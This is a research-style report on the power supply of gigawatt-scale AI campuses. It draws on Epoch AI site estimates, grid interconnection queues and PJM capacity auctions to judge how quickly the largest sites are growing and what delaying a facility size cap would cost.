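# Power supply and the growth of the largest AI campuses to 2030: gas turbines, on-site generation, grid connections and the cost of delaying a size cap

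## Gigawatt campuses, their power supply and the idea of a size cap

An AI campus is a group of buildings at one location, full of specialized computer chips that train and run AI models. The largest one operating in November 2026, at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of electrical capacity for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Amazon owns it and the AI company Anthropic uses it. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, and a 1 GW site draws as much electricity as around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Several companies are building sites of 1.5 to 2 GW. Some people who worry about advanced AI want governments to agree on a maximum size, and the urgency of such a cap depends partly on how fast the owners can get electricity.

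Any count of campuses, or law that caps their size, depends on where one campus ends and the next begins. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites through satellite images, permits and company filings, groups buildings that are near each other, hold AI hardware and have the same hardware owner or operator. Its rule of thumb for "near" is less than 10 km, and the buildings need not share a network. This report defines a campus, or site, slightly more narrowly, as one location where the buildings share power and networking, and counts it as a single facility. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts looked for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in a business park at New Albany, Ohio, and also found an Amazon site and a Microsoft site. These count as three campuses, despite being close together, because they have different owners.

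### Why size means power

Floor area is a poor measure of an AI site because the machines inside use so much power for their size. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet of 72 chips a little over two meters tall, uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Chip counts are also a poor measure, since one company's chip may do several times the work of another's. Power is a better measure because it limits how much hardware of any kind a site can run, and cost rises with it. In Epoch AI's cost model, each gigawatt of computing hardware costs $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works.

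Analysts can also estimate a building's power from outside, because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, and the equipment that removes the heat stands on the roof or beside the building. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, measured the fans at 5.5 meters across, and estimated the cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit document gave nearly the same figure. The estimate can be badly wrong if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI's model for cooling towers once gave 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, and the units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The group thinks its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so most of the site sizes quoted in public are accurate to perhaps one significant figure.

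### From gigawatts to chips

The size of a campus can be given as IT power or facility power, and news reports often confuse the two. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware alone, meaning the AI chips, the other parts of their servers, and the switches that link the servers. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power at full load is the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence about a particular site. Air cooling raises the ratio. So does hot weather, which is why the peak figure is higher than the yearly averages that companies publish, such as Google's 1.09 for 2025.

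A campus with 1 GW of IT power needs 1.2 GW of facility power if the ratio of facility power to IT power is 1.2, and 1.4 GW if the ratio is 1.4. The 200 MW difference is as much as a sizable data center uses. The 96 sites that Epoch AI covers have a total of 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, a ratio of 1.3.

The number of chips that 1 GW can power depends on the chip model. Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is a good example because its owner, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), disclosed the figures in a stock-market filing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reports that the first cluster had about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 210 MW of server power, or 1.9 kilowatts per processor. Epoch AI adds 14% for switches and other equipment outside the servers, which brings IT power to 239 MW. At that rate, 1 GW of IT power would support about 460,000 processors (this and the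 other conversions in this section were calculated for this reference).

To compare sites with different chips, analysts divide each site's total peak speed by that of an H100, an older Nvidia chip, and give the result in H100-equivalents. An H100 peaks at just under 2 × 10^15 operations per second in the 8-bit arithmetic that most frontier training uses. The 110,000 processors in Memphis equal 278,000 H100s, or roughly two and a half each, and 1 GW of IT power runs about 1.2 million H100-equivalents with these chips. At New Carlisle, where Amazon uses its own Trainium chips, the figure is only about 0.8 million per gigawatt. One million per gigawatt is a fair approximation for 2026.

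The ratio of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt will soon be too low. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) describes a campus that matched it in July 2026, with 446,000 H100-equivalents on 369 MW. Epoch AI projects that the campus will have 4.5 million on 2,263 MW in 2028, or about 2 million per gigawatt, because later buildings will hold newer chips.

A power plant's nameplate capacity is what it can produce at full output. Its accredited capacity is the smaller amount that planners count on when the grid is under strain. Accredited capacity is lower because machines break down, fuel runs short and the wind drops. A campus with 1.3 GW of facility power therefore can't safely rely on generators with a nameplate capacity of 1.3 GW, since a single failure would leave it short. Epoch AI estimates that average power use is 60–80% of a site's capacity because of idle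 time and maintenance, but the site's supplier has to be ready for the peak.

### Three ways to supply a campus

- Grid only: the campus takes all its working power from the regional transmission system and keeps backup generators, usually diesel, for outages.
- Grid plus on-site plant: power plants on or beside the campus share the load with a grid connection.
- Off-grid: on-site plants carry the whole load, with no working grid connection.

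On-site generation means power plants that serve the campus directly. It is also called behind-the-meter generation, because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter. Currently it mostly means burning natural gas.

A campus may change how it gets its power as it grows. The plan for OpenAI's Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, was to start with on-site gas and connect to the grid to expand. SpaceXAI's older Memphis site, Colossus 1, started up in September 2024, four months after the first mobile gas generators arrived; by May 2025 it was receiving 150 MW from the grid and had asked for 150 MW more, according to Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. Epoch AI expects that even sites built around their own power plants will almost always connect to the grid at some point. Off-grid supply is therefore usually temporary, and the industry calls the generation that provides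 it bridge power.

Grid service can be firm, which the utility guarantees at all hours, or non-firm, which it may cut when the grid is short of capacity. A campus that accepts non-firm service may get connected sooner, because the grid doesn't have to be able to supply it when demand is highest. Epoch AI describes a similar arrangement, data center flexibility, in which a site cuts its load deeply for around 1% to 5% of the time, at moments of peak demand, in exchange for power it couldn't otherwise have had. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) writes that the US grid could accommodate another 76 GW if data centers gave up 0.25% of their annual consumption at peak times, but cautions that if this were easy, data centers would already be doing it.

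### What a facility cap would limit

A facility cap is a legal or treaty limit on the power or computing capacity of any single AI site. A limit of 1 GW on facility power would reward efficient cooling, because it would allow 833 MW of IT power at a site with a facility-to-IT power ratio of 1.2 but only 714 MW at a ratio of 1.4. It would also allow more computing each year as hardware improved. The energy efficiency of AI hardware has been improving by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and at that rate a fixed amount of power runs about twice as much computing after two years. A limit in H100-equivalents would be a more stable limit on computing, but inspectors would need to know which chips are inside, and satellite images can't show that. Epoch AI often has to infer the chips at a site from who bought what in the previous quarter.

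The case for capping sites, rather than companies or models, starts with training. Epoch AI writes that more capacity at a single site makes it easier to train more capable models. Training spreads one calculation over many chips that must keep exchanging results, and a network spanning several sites has more points of failure. One big site may also cost less to build than five small ones, and it needs approval from only one set of local authorities.

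Big sites are also easy to find and count because they have rows of cooling units and backup generators, a substation and, during construction, thousands of workers. Abilene had around 3,000 in July 2025. Few countries could host many such sites. Epoch AI expected US AI data centers to need 20 to 30 GW in total by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of American generating capacity and 2.5% of China's, but around half of France's and 90% of Britain's. An agreement that bound the United States and China would cover most of the places where the largest sites are likely to be built, at least for the next few years.

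Both arguments have weaknesses. Epoch AI points out that the largest site is not necessarily the largest training cluster, because the owner may split it among many jobs or customers. Companies can also train one model across several linked campuses. So far they have done this only below the frontier, but Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov sketched a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites in an October 2025 report for Epoch AI. They thought developers would probably build multi-gigawatt sites before spreading training this way. Amazon's standard data center building is harder to recognize because it has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips run hotter. Its database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, but it gives priority to the largest sites and probably misses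 few of them.

No international agreement or US federal law caps the size of an AI site. New York has come closest among the American states. *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* (Randolph, 2026) reports that on July 14, 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a pause of up to a year on new data centers able to draw 50 MW or more. The order exempts projects whose applications for certain state permits were already complete, and is meant to give officials time to work out how to measure the effects on electricity, water and nearby communities. It doesn't affect the giant campuses in Indiana, Tennessee and Texas. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it. Most other restrictions are municipal, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026)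 found that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. These measures respond to local worries about bills, water and air. They may well slow particular projects, but none of them limits what a company may build elsewhere.

### Would a delay cost much?

Governments may need another year or two to negotiate a size cap. If power shortages are already limiting sites, the largest campus will be little bigger by then than it is today, and the delay will matter little. If they aren't, the cap will have to restrain larger sites with each year of delay. The record for a single site's IT power has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Existing campuses are also harder to restrain than planned ones. A campus costs $38 billion per gigawatt, so the owner of an oversized site has a strong reason to fight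 the rule or demand an exemption.

Informed people disagree about how serious the power shortage is. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, considers it serious. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a CSIS paper, reports waits of up to seven years for power in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, and cloud companies that can't get enough electricity to run the chips they already own. Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that American projects still move faster than those in most countries, but that grid capacity and permitting rules are tightening and political opposition is growing.

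Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI, however, argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Ostrovsky reasons that electricity is cheap compared with chips, so a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay whatever it takes to power them. Both sides cite Musk's first Memphis site. CSIS sees the rented generators there, which cost far more to run than a large power station, as a sign of how bad the wait for the grid had become. Ostrovsky points out that the site had 140 MW running after 122 days, and concludes that a determined buyer can get around the wait. Both readings can be right at 140 MW, but a campus of several gigawatts would need well over ten times as much generating equipment. Whether anyone can buy and install that much at a similar speed depends on the capacity of factories and pipelines and the availability of crews.

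The most useful evidence is how long a large grid connection takes, when a turbine ordered today would arrive, how many smaller machines the factories can produce, and how often the resulting power supply runs as planned. Announcements are much less useful, because plans change. Crusoe, a developer, cut its plans for the Goodnight campus in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four. Delays can also mislead, because a late site isn't always short of power. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin campus in January 2025, and by May 2026 it was regrading land there for a new nine-building design. A delay is evidence that power is the constraint only if the developer already has finished buildings or chips that it can't power.

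Even a firm limit on the size of single sites might not stop training runs from growing. Ostrovsky notes that the largest US power plant can generate around 7 GW, while training a frontier model could take 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue. Ostrovsky doubts that this gap would stop the companies, which could connect several campuses with fiber-optic cable.

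## How large the largest sites are and what is under construction

The largest site has reached about an eighth of 10 GW. On November 30, 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's newer campus in Memphis, at 1,246 MW of IT power. New Carlisle had 1,037 MW, Stargate Abilene 824 MW, Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio 676 MW and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta campus in Georgia 636 MW.

This order is only days old. On November 27 Epoch AI still ranked New Carlisle first and had Colossus 2 at 946 MW, a figure that went back to June. The new figure is about halfway between those 946 MW and the 1,531 MW that Epoch AI expects once a third building opens there in early 2027. With cooling and losses, Colossus 2 could now need 1.5 to 1.7 GW at full load, depending on whether its ratio of facility power to IT power is nearer 1.2 or 1.4. (That range is arithmetic done for this reference, as are the other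 conversions, curve fits and time intervals in this section that have no source beside them.)

Colossus 2 leads by more in computing capacity, with 1.48 million H100-equivalents against 1.02 million at Abilene. New Carlisle, which runs on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, drops to third with 0.82 million.

### Where the figures come from

Epoch AI uses satellite images partly to date construction. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, coarse images every few days that are detailed enough to show cleared land and new roofs. The analysts buy sharper images, with pixels of 30 cm or less, to count the fans on each cooling unit.

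Epoch AI usually estimates IT power from a site's cooling equipment, as at Google's building in Omaha. It uses a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, then subtracts an allowance for heat that doesn't come from the computers. Where it knows the number of chips, as at Colossus 2, it uses that instead. It considers the chip count more reliable but can seldom get one.

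Air-quality permits for backup diesel generators help check a site's power capacity because they list the number and size of the generators. This used to be a good guide to peak load, but the largest AI sites increasingly install less backup than they would need to run everything. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six separate indications of facility power per building, from sources including the substations, cooling, chips and company statements. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

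The cooling estimate has the widest error. In theory, a cooling unit's capacity could be double or half what the model predicts, depending on how hard the operator runs it, but the model's results have so far been between 77% and 118% of the available reference values. Epoch AI's overall error factor of 1.4 would put New Carlisle between 740 and 1,450 MW, with a one-in-five chance that it is outside that range. So the order of the top two sites isn't certain. The figure for Colossus 2 is probably more reliable, at least up to 946 MW, because SpaceXAI's stock-market filing gives chip numbers and server power for the phases up to that point.

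The dates when buildings start operating are less certain than their sizes. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, unless cooling or power equipment is visibly missing. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* applies that rule to the site's latest two buildings, adds four months for unfinished equipment, and counts them as operating from October 19, 2026, though the most recent detailed image is from June. The last direct confirmation at New Carlisle came in October 2025, when the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running, which is consistent with 398 MW. The evidence for Abilene is better. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* quotes Oracle, which owns the chips, as saying that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW, by September 10. The last 206 MW is inferred from how long an earlier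 building took.

### The record since 2024

The record for largest single site has passed back and forth between a few campuses. The dates below are when Epoch AI thinks each site reached the stated size, except the last, which is when the estimate was published.

| Date | Largest site | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion, Nebraska | 237 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1, Memphis | 278 |
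| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 398 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 |
| October 2026 | New Carlisle | 1,037 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,246 |

Axel Campos and Ben Cottier of Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the record size was doubling every ten months, or growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year. They had only the first six of these points. Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of size over time gives a doubling time of 10.1 months for those six points and about 11 months for all eight.

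Eight points is a small sample, and they aren't independent, since four come from New Carlisle, where Amazon has been opening near-identical buildings in batches. The trend reflects the construction schedules of three companies, and a single batch opening a few months late would move it noticeably. If Epoch AI's size estimates were all too high by the same proportion, the doubling time would be unchanged.

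Computing capacity has grown faster. Cottier's analysis for Epoch AI in June 2026 found that the record for H100-equivalents at one site was doubling every seven months, or growing by a factor of 3.3 a year. It used the same kind of log-linear regression, fitted to ten past records starting in August 2024. To test how much data errors might matter, Cottier ran 1,000 simulations that randomly shifted each site's size and date before identifying the record-holders and refitting the line. The middle 90% of results ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, equivalent to doubling every ten to five months, roughly. Cottier calls this an illustrative range rather than a true confidence interval, and thinks the data probably lack at least one record-holder.

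Some of the ten points have already changed. In June, Prometheus appeared to have taken the computing record twice, in February and May 2026. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* now gives that site only 419,000 H100-equivalents in May, well behind New Carlisle's 686,000, so it never held the record. The trend holds after the figures are revised and Colossus 2's latest expansion is added, with a doubling time of a little under seven months.

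Computing at the largest sites is growing by a factor of 3.3 a year and power by a factor of 2.3, which implies that computing per watt improves by a bit over 40% a year, about what Epoch AI reports for AI hardware in general. On these trends, a cap set at twice the size of today's largest site would start to limit growth in ten or eleven months if governments wrote it in megawatts, and in about seven if they wrote it in H100-equivalents.

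### Sites under construction

The projects under way suggest that power, at least, will grow more slowly than that. These are the five largest on Epoch AI's list by planned IT power, with current figures updated where newer ones exist.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power now (MW) | Projected IT power (MW) | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 369 | 2,263 | May 2028 |
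| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 1,925 | March 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | 0 | 1,750 | December 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 0 | 1,632 | January 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,531 | February 2027 |

A sixth site, Stargate Shackelford in Texas, should reach 1,400 MW in November 2028. Epoch AI estimates dates for the site's later buildings by adding six months for installation and testing to the completion dates in a state register.

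Most of the other dates rest on weaker evidence. Two thirds of the Wisconsin total depends on nine buildings whose sites contractors were still leveling in May 2026, and Epoch AI assumes an average build time of two years from then. For New Carlisle, its analysts reached March 2028 by adding 22 months, the time the first sixteen buildings took from a similar stage, to May 2026, when they saw foundations. But in a note on an image from June 3, they describe the same land as bare, with no foundations visible. If the June reading is right, March 2028 is probably too early.

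Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* reports that the campus had no finished roofs in June 2026. A stormwater permit for the site gives a completion date of the end of 2027, to which Epoch AI added a year as a precaution. Hyperion is further along, with roofs on its first two buildings by April 2026, and its completion date comes from Meta.

If all five sites are built on schedule, the capacity of the largest site will rise from 1,246 MW now to 2,263 MW in May 2028, a doubling time of about 20 months. On the earlier trend of doubling every ten months, it would reach around 4.6 GW by then. The actual gap may be smaller, because Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started, and a site not yet listed could be built quickly. Colossus 2 went from land clearing to 946 MW in under 16 months, so a campus begun in early 2027 could be among the largest by the summer of 2028.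 But it would have to be about twice the size of anything now under construction to match the ten-month trend.

Computing capacity should hold up better, because the new sites will have newer chips. Stargate New Mexico, for example, would have 5.1 million H100-equivalents to Fairwater Wisconsin's 4.5 million, while using about three quarters as much power. Cottier expected nothing meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, then a return to the trend around the turn of the year as Hyperion and QTS Cedar Rapids, a campus in Iowa, come into use.

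Hyperion is evidence against electricity supply being the cause of the slower growth in megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, the grid equipment for a 1.8 GW load is due to go into service in December 2026, more than a year before the first computers start. Fairwater Wisconsin may be similar. MISO, the regional grid operator, was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in Mount Pleasant in 2026, while Epoch AI expects the campus to have 737 MW of IT power in February 2027. This evidence is weaker because MISO's plan doesn't show that the connection is live.

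### Announcements of 5 GW and more

No site under construction is close to the size of the largest proposals reported in the press. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) lists the seven biggest proposals announced by the end of 2025. The largest is an 11 GW campus at Amarillo, Texas, from the developer Fermi America and the Texas Tech University System. The others are Wonder Valley in Alberta (7.5 GW), Hyperion (7 GW), three 5 GW campuses in Abu Dhabi and at Laredo and Pecos County in Texas, and a 4.5 GW campus at Homer City, Pennsylvania. The seven total 45 GW, more than twice the combined facility power of all 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks.

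An announcement usually commits the developer to very little. It may help to attract lenders or a tenant, but it doesn't reserve a turbine or a grid connection, and the developer can reduce the announced capacity later without penalty. Hyperion, Meta's Louisiana site, is in both lists and shows how much the figures can differ. Uptime Institute lists it at 7 GW and Meta says 5 GW, but Epoch AI estimates 1.6 GW of IT power, close to the 1.8 GW that Meta has requested from the grid. Epoch AI has found no concrete evidence that the Louisiana site alone will reach 5 GW. At the Stargate site in Lordstown, Ohio, Epoch AI found cleared land in early 2026 but no large-scale data center construction, and expected no more than 0.3 GW.

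Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, has tracked more than 350 proposals of over 100 MW since 2021. Of those announced from 2021 to 2024, only 12% had early phases running by January 2026, and another 37% were moving ahead. Developers had formally canceled 3%, and the rest were stalled, delayed or uncertain. Projects that will never be built can therefore remain listed as proposals for years.

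Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of all proposed projects and half of the built projects to reach their planned power, so it concludes that only 25% of the planned power will ever be in use. This looks a little low, because the finished projects that fall short of their plans would still use some power. But even at 40%, proposals would be a poor guide to how much power the sites will use. Proposals nevertheless doubled from 89 GW in 2024 to 181 GW in 2025, and the institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that they stayed at the 2025 level in the first half of 2026.

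### How the 2025 forecasts turned out

Construction that is well under way is much easier to predict. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five sites would reach 1 GW, and enough time has passed to check those forecasts. They were for facility power, so the comparison below converts Epoch AI's current timelines from IT power to facility power.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW of facility power | Outcome | Slippage |
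|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | Not reached | 8 months so far |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | Expected January to July 2027 | 8 to 14 months |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 (estimated) | 4 months |

All five sites were late. The three that reached 1 GW did so two to four months behind schedule, a short delay for projects of this size. Colossus 2 took about 15 months from land clearing to 1 GW; its owner had projected 12. New Carlisle took 25 months and Abilene 29. A government that spends two years negotiating a cap should therefore expect some sites that were empty fields at the start to be over 1 GW by the end.

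The forecast misjudged the size of Fairwater Atlanta, which it called Microsoft Fayetteville and described as borderline, more than its timing. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* reports that all four of Microsoft's known buildings have been operating since June 2026, with 636 MW of IT power, and projects no further growth. This IT power corresponds to 760 to 890 MW of facility power. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will be the tenant.

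Epoch AI gives no cause for the delays at New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene. At Colossus 2 in January 2026, crews were still installing cooling arrays, batteries and gas turbines at the same time, so the images don't show which of them held up the rest. After Oracle posted in April that 200 MW was operating at Abilene, Epoch AI moved its forecast for the last two buildings there from July to November, according to its *Changelog*. Abilene's on-site power plant had looked complete in March, and its main substation looked complete by late July. Late power could have delayed the later buildings, but nobody has shown that it did.

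Prometheus, by contrast, has slipped partly because of a change in what is counted and partly because it lacks electricity. In April 2026 Epoch AI removed six buildings from the site's total after an industry expert said they weren't part of the AI cluster. The table gives a range because the ratio of facility power to IT power is uncertain. Meta houses much of the cluster in large weatherproof tents, in groups of six, and each group depends on its own gas-fired plant. An infrared drone video from August 31, 2026 showed about 139 MW of the 200 MW of turbines running at one plant, and heat coming from four of the six tents beside it. Twelve more tents to the north looked finished but were waiting for power. Epoch AI estimated that six of these would start by the end of November, when a second plant was due. The other six need a third plant, which the project schedule puts in the third quarter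 of 2028, almost two years after the tents were ready.

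## Connecting a campus to the grid

A developer can often finish a campus before the grid is ready to supply it. According to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026), a gigawatt of new demand can appear in 12 to 18 months, much less time than it takes to build power plants to serve it. PJM runs the grid and the electricity market for 67 million people in the District of Columbia and all or parts of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois. Epoch AI's records show campuses taking 15 to 29 months to reach 1 GW, which is still fast by grid standards. A campus may be delayed because the lines and substations can't carry enough power to the site, or because the region has too few power plants.

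### From request to energization

The developer first asks the local utility for a connection, and tells it how much power the campus will need and when. Then comes a deposit. In the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the grid operator for much of the central United States, a large user pays a $10,000 application fee and a $100,000 study deposit. It pays another $200,000 if engineers have to model very fast electrical disturbances, and sometimes $25,000 for a supplementary study. These figures come from FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), one of six orders on large users that the federal regulator issued in June. The total, $335,000, is about a hundred-thousandth of what a 1 GW campus costs. (This is arithmetic done for this reference, as are the other conversions and projections in this section that have no source beside them.)

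Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) describes the studies that follow, which are roughly similar on every major American grid. Engineers simulate the flow of power at peak demand with the new campus added, look for equipment that would overload, and estimate the cost of upgrading it. The developer then decides whether to go on. In a second study, engineers work out how to connect the site physically and what that would cost. If the developer accepts that cost too, the parties sign an agreement and the utility starts building. PJM (2026) expects the study stage to take about two years under its present process.

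Data centers need extra study because of how they react to trouble on the grid. On July 22, 2026, after a routine disturbance on the transmission system, data centers drawing nearly 3.9 GW switched to their own generators without warning. PJM (2026) calls it the largest such transfer in its history. The sudden loss of demand affected voltage and frequency across the eastern grid. PJM managed it safely, but a single 1 GW campus could cause about a quarter of that loss. In November PJM asked FERC to approve rules on when data centers must stay connected.

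The slowest step is often upgrading the network with new lines, heavier cables or bigger transformers, sometimes far from the campus. Buckeye Power, an Ohio cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of demand growth in Dominion's zone, which includes Northern Virginia, had led to around $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. Data centers accounted for most of the growth. At that rate, a 1 GW campus would require $1.2 billion of transmission investment, about 3% of the campus's own $38 billion cost. A developer could afford that, which fits Ostrovsky's argument that money is seldom the obstacle. But a utility needs years to plan a line, get permits and build it. In a survey that Works in Progress cites, power plant developers named transmission construction as the top cause of delay.

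The campus also needs its own substation. Its transformers lower the voltage from the transmission lines to a level the buildings can use, and its circuit breakers cut the supply if something fails. Manufacturers build the largest transformers and breakers to order, and buyers often wait years for them. A developer can save time by ordering this equipment before the studies finish, but risks owning it for a site that never gets a connection.

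Energization, when the utility switches on the supply, usually happens in stages. The first Memphis site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it started up in 2024, and was receiving 150 MW by the following May. A staged supply can work for a campus that opens one building at a time, if grid capacity is added as fast as the buildings open.

The time needed to connect a campus varies. A large new user in PJM would ordinarily need two years of study and a few years of construction, and the seven-year waits that CSIS reports from Northern Virginia are probably near the upper end. A connection can also be ready early, as at Meta's Hyperion campus, where the grid equipment should be ready a year before the first computers.

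### Two queues

Power plants and large users wait in separate queues for a grid connection, and the best-known statistics are about the plants. According to Works in Progress, the median plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from first request to signed agreement was 34 months. On every American grid, the plants waiting to connect have more capacity than the grid's peak demand.

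MISO, which runs the grid between Minnesota and Louisiana, has a plan to speed up its older interconnection studies. *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process* (Howland, 2026) puts the affected part of its plant queue at about 125 GW of generation and storage. PJM has cleared more of its backlog. By February 2026 it had finished studying about 57 GW of projects and had signed or offered agreements for them, and it had another 30 GW in its next study group. PJM promises new applicants an answer in one to two years, which would be a large improvement, but operators have promised faster studies before. In June, the industry association Advanced Energy United saw progress on the reforms but no evidence yet that operators were processing requests more quickly (Howland, *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform*, 2026).

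The queue for large users is harder to measure. In October 2025, data centers were asking to connect 143.5 GW of demand to ERCOT, the Texas grid, compared with a record demand of 85.9 GW for the whole grid. That count is over a year old.

PJM has no queue for large users (PJM, 2026). A utility that already buys transmission service from PJM notifies it of a new customer, and reports the large users it expects so that PJM can adjust its demand forecast. Twelve utilities presented requests for such adjustments in September 2026. AES Ohio told FERC in late 2025 that it expected 6.3 GW of new demand by 2032, which would nearly triple its peak. ComEd, the utility for the Chicago area, raised its expected increase for 2040 to 11 GW, from 5 GW a year earlier. PJM forecast 30 GW of data center growth across its region between 2024 and 2030.

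Much of this demand will never appear. A request costs little and takes years to answer, so a developer who doesn't know which site will get power first has good reason to apply at several. Some apply before they have a customer. Each extra request slows the studies, and the longer wait gives other developers a reason to file more. When a project withdraws, engineers may have to redo the studies for every project behind it in the queue, because the upgrades it would have paid for won't be built. Works in Progress describes an extreme case in which a restudy raised the upgrade bill for a 242 MW wind farm from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm was running.

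Developers have withdrawn 72% of all connection requests made since 2000. If large users in Texas dropped out at that rate, the 143.5 GW would shrink to about 40 GW, which is still nearly half of the state's record demand. The comparison is loose because the 72% figure mostly reflects power plants.

Grid operators have started to filter connection requests. PJM now makes utilities ask their large customers whether they have applied elsewhere, and for the next few years of its demand forecast it looks for firm commitments, such as one to begin construction. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a fast-track group, on the grounds that a developer knows better than any official whether a project is real. The owners of AI campuses could outbid almost anyone, so an auction would move the largest sites to the front of the line, and governments could not then rely on queues to hold those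 sites back.

### Too little generating capacity

A campus with good transmission lines still needs power plants to supply it. PJM secures supply through capacity auctions, in which owners promise that their plants will be available in a future year. It counts each plant at its accredited capacity, not its nameplate capacity. The 202 GW of nameplate capacity in PJM's territory yielded only about 149 GW of accredited commitments in the latest auction, or roughly three quarters. Some of the difference comes from plants that didn't take part.

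The amount PJM needs depends on three numbers. PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* gives the formula:

Reliability requirement = forecast peak demand × (1 + target reserve margin) × average accreditation factor

With a reserve margin of 20% and an accreditation factor of about 0.74, each extra gigawatt of peak demand raises the requirement for accredited capacity by 1 × 1.20 × 0.74, or 0.89 GW. Meeting that requirement takes about 1.2 GW of nameplate capacity from average power plants, so a campus with 1 GW of facility power needs more than 1 GW of new plants for the grid to keep the same reserve margin.

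In December 2025, the grid operator PJM held its capacity auction for the year starting in June 2027. For the first time, the auction secured less capacity than the region as a whole required. The shortfall was slightly larger in the next auction, in July 2026 (PJM, 2026).

| | 2027/28 | 2028/29 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared in the auction (accredited MW) | 134,478 | 138,318 |
| Supplied by utilities outside the auction (MW) | 11,299 | 10,864 |
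| Total (MW) | 145,777 | 149,182 |
| Shortfall against the requirement (MW) | 6,517 | 6,831 |
| Reserve margin | 14.4% | 14.7% |
| Price cap ($ per MW per day) | 333.44 | 325.00 |

The target margin for 2027/28 was 20%, the level at which PJM expects to run out of power no more than once in ten years. Each 1 GW campus would add 0.89 GW to the requirement, so the 6.5 GW shortfall is about what seven of them would add. A higher price would have helped only a little, because just 810 MW had been offered at prices above the cap and the rest of the missing capacity didn't exist.

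A shortfall would leave PJM with thinner reserves and a higher risk of blackouts, but it wouldn't make them certain, and the auction results don't automatically stop a new campus from connecting. The trend is worrying, though, because PJM's peak forecast rose by about 2,000 MW between the two auctions, while new plants and upgrades added only 525 MW of accredited capacity. Cleared capacity rose by more than that without further construction, partly because PJM raised the accreditation of gas plants and partly because some existing plants that had skipped the earlier auction took part in the later one.

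PJM and its critics disagree about the cause. PJM blames a surge in demand just after its region retired 54 GW of old plants, and says that permits and equipment now delay new plants more than its own studies do. Critics blame the queue. Works in Progress points out that many gigawatts of renewable projects have waited five years or more, and that PJM's capacity bill rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a year. It estimates that connecting 30% of those projects would have cut the bill by 63%.

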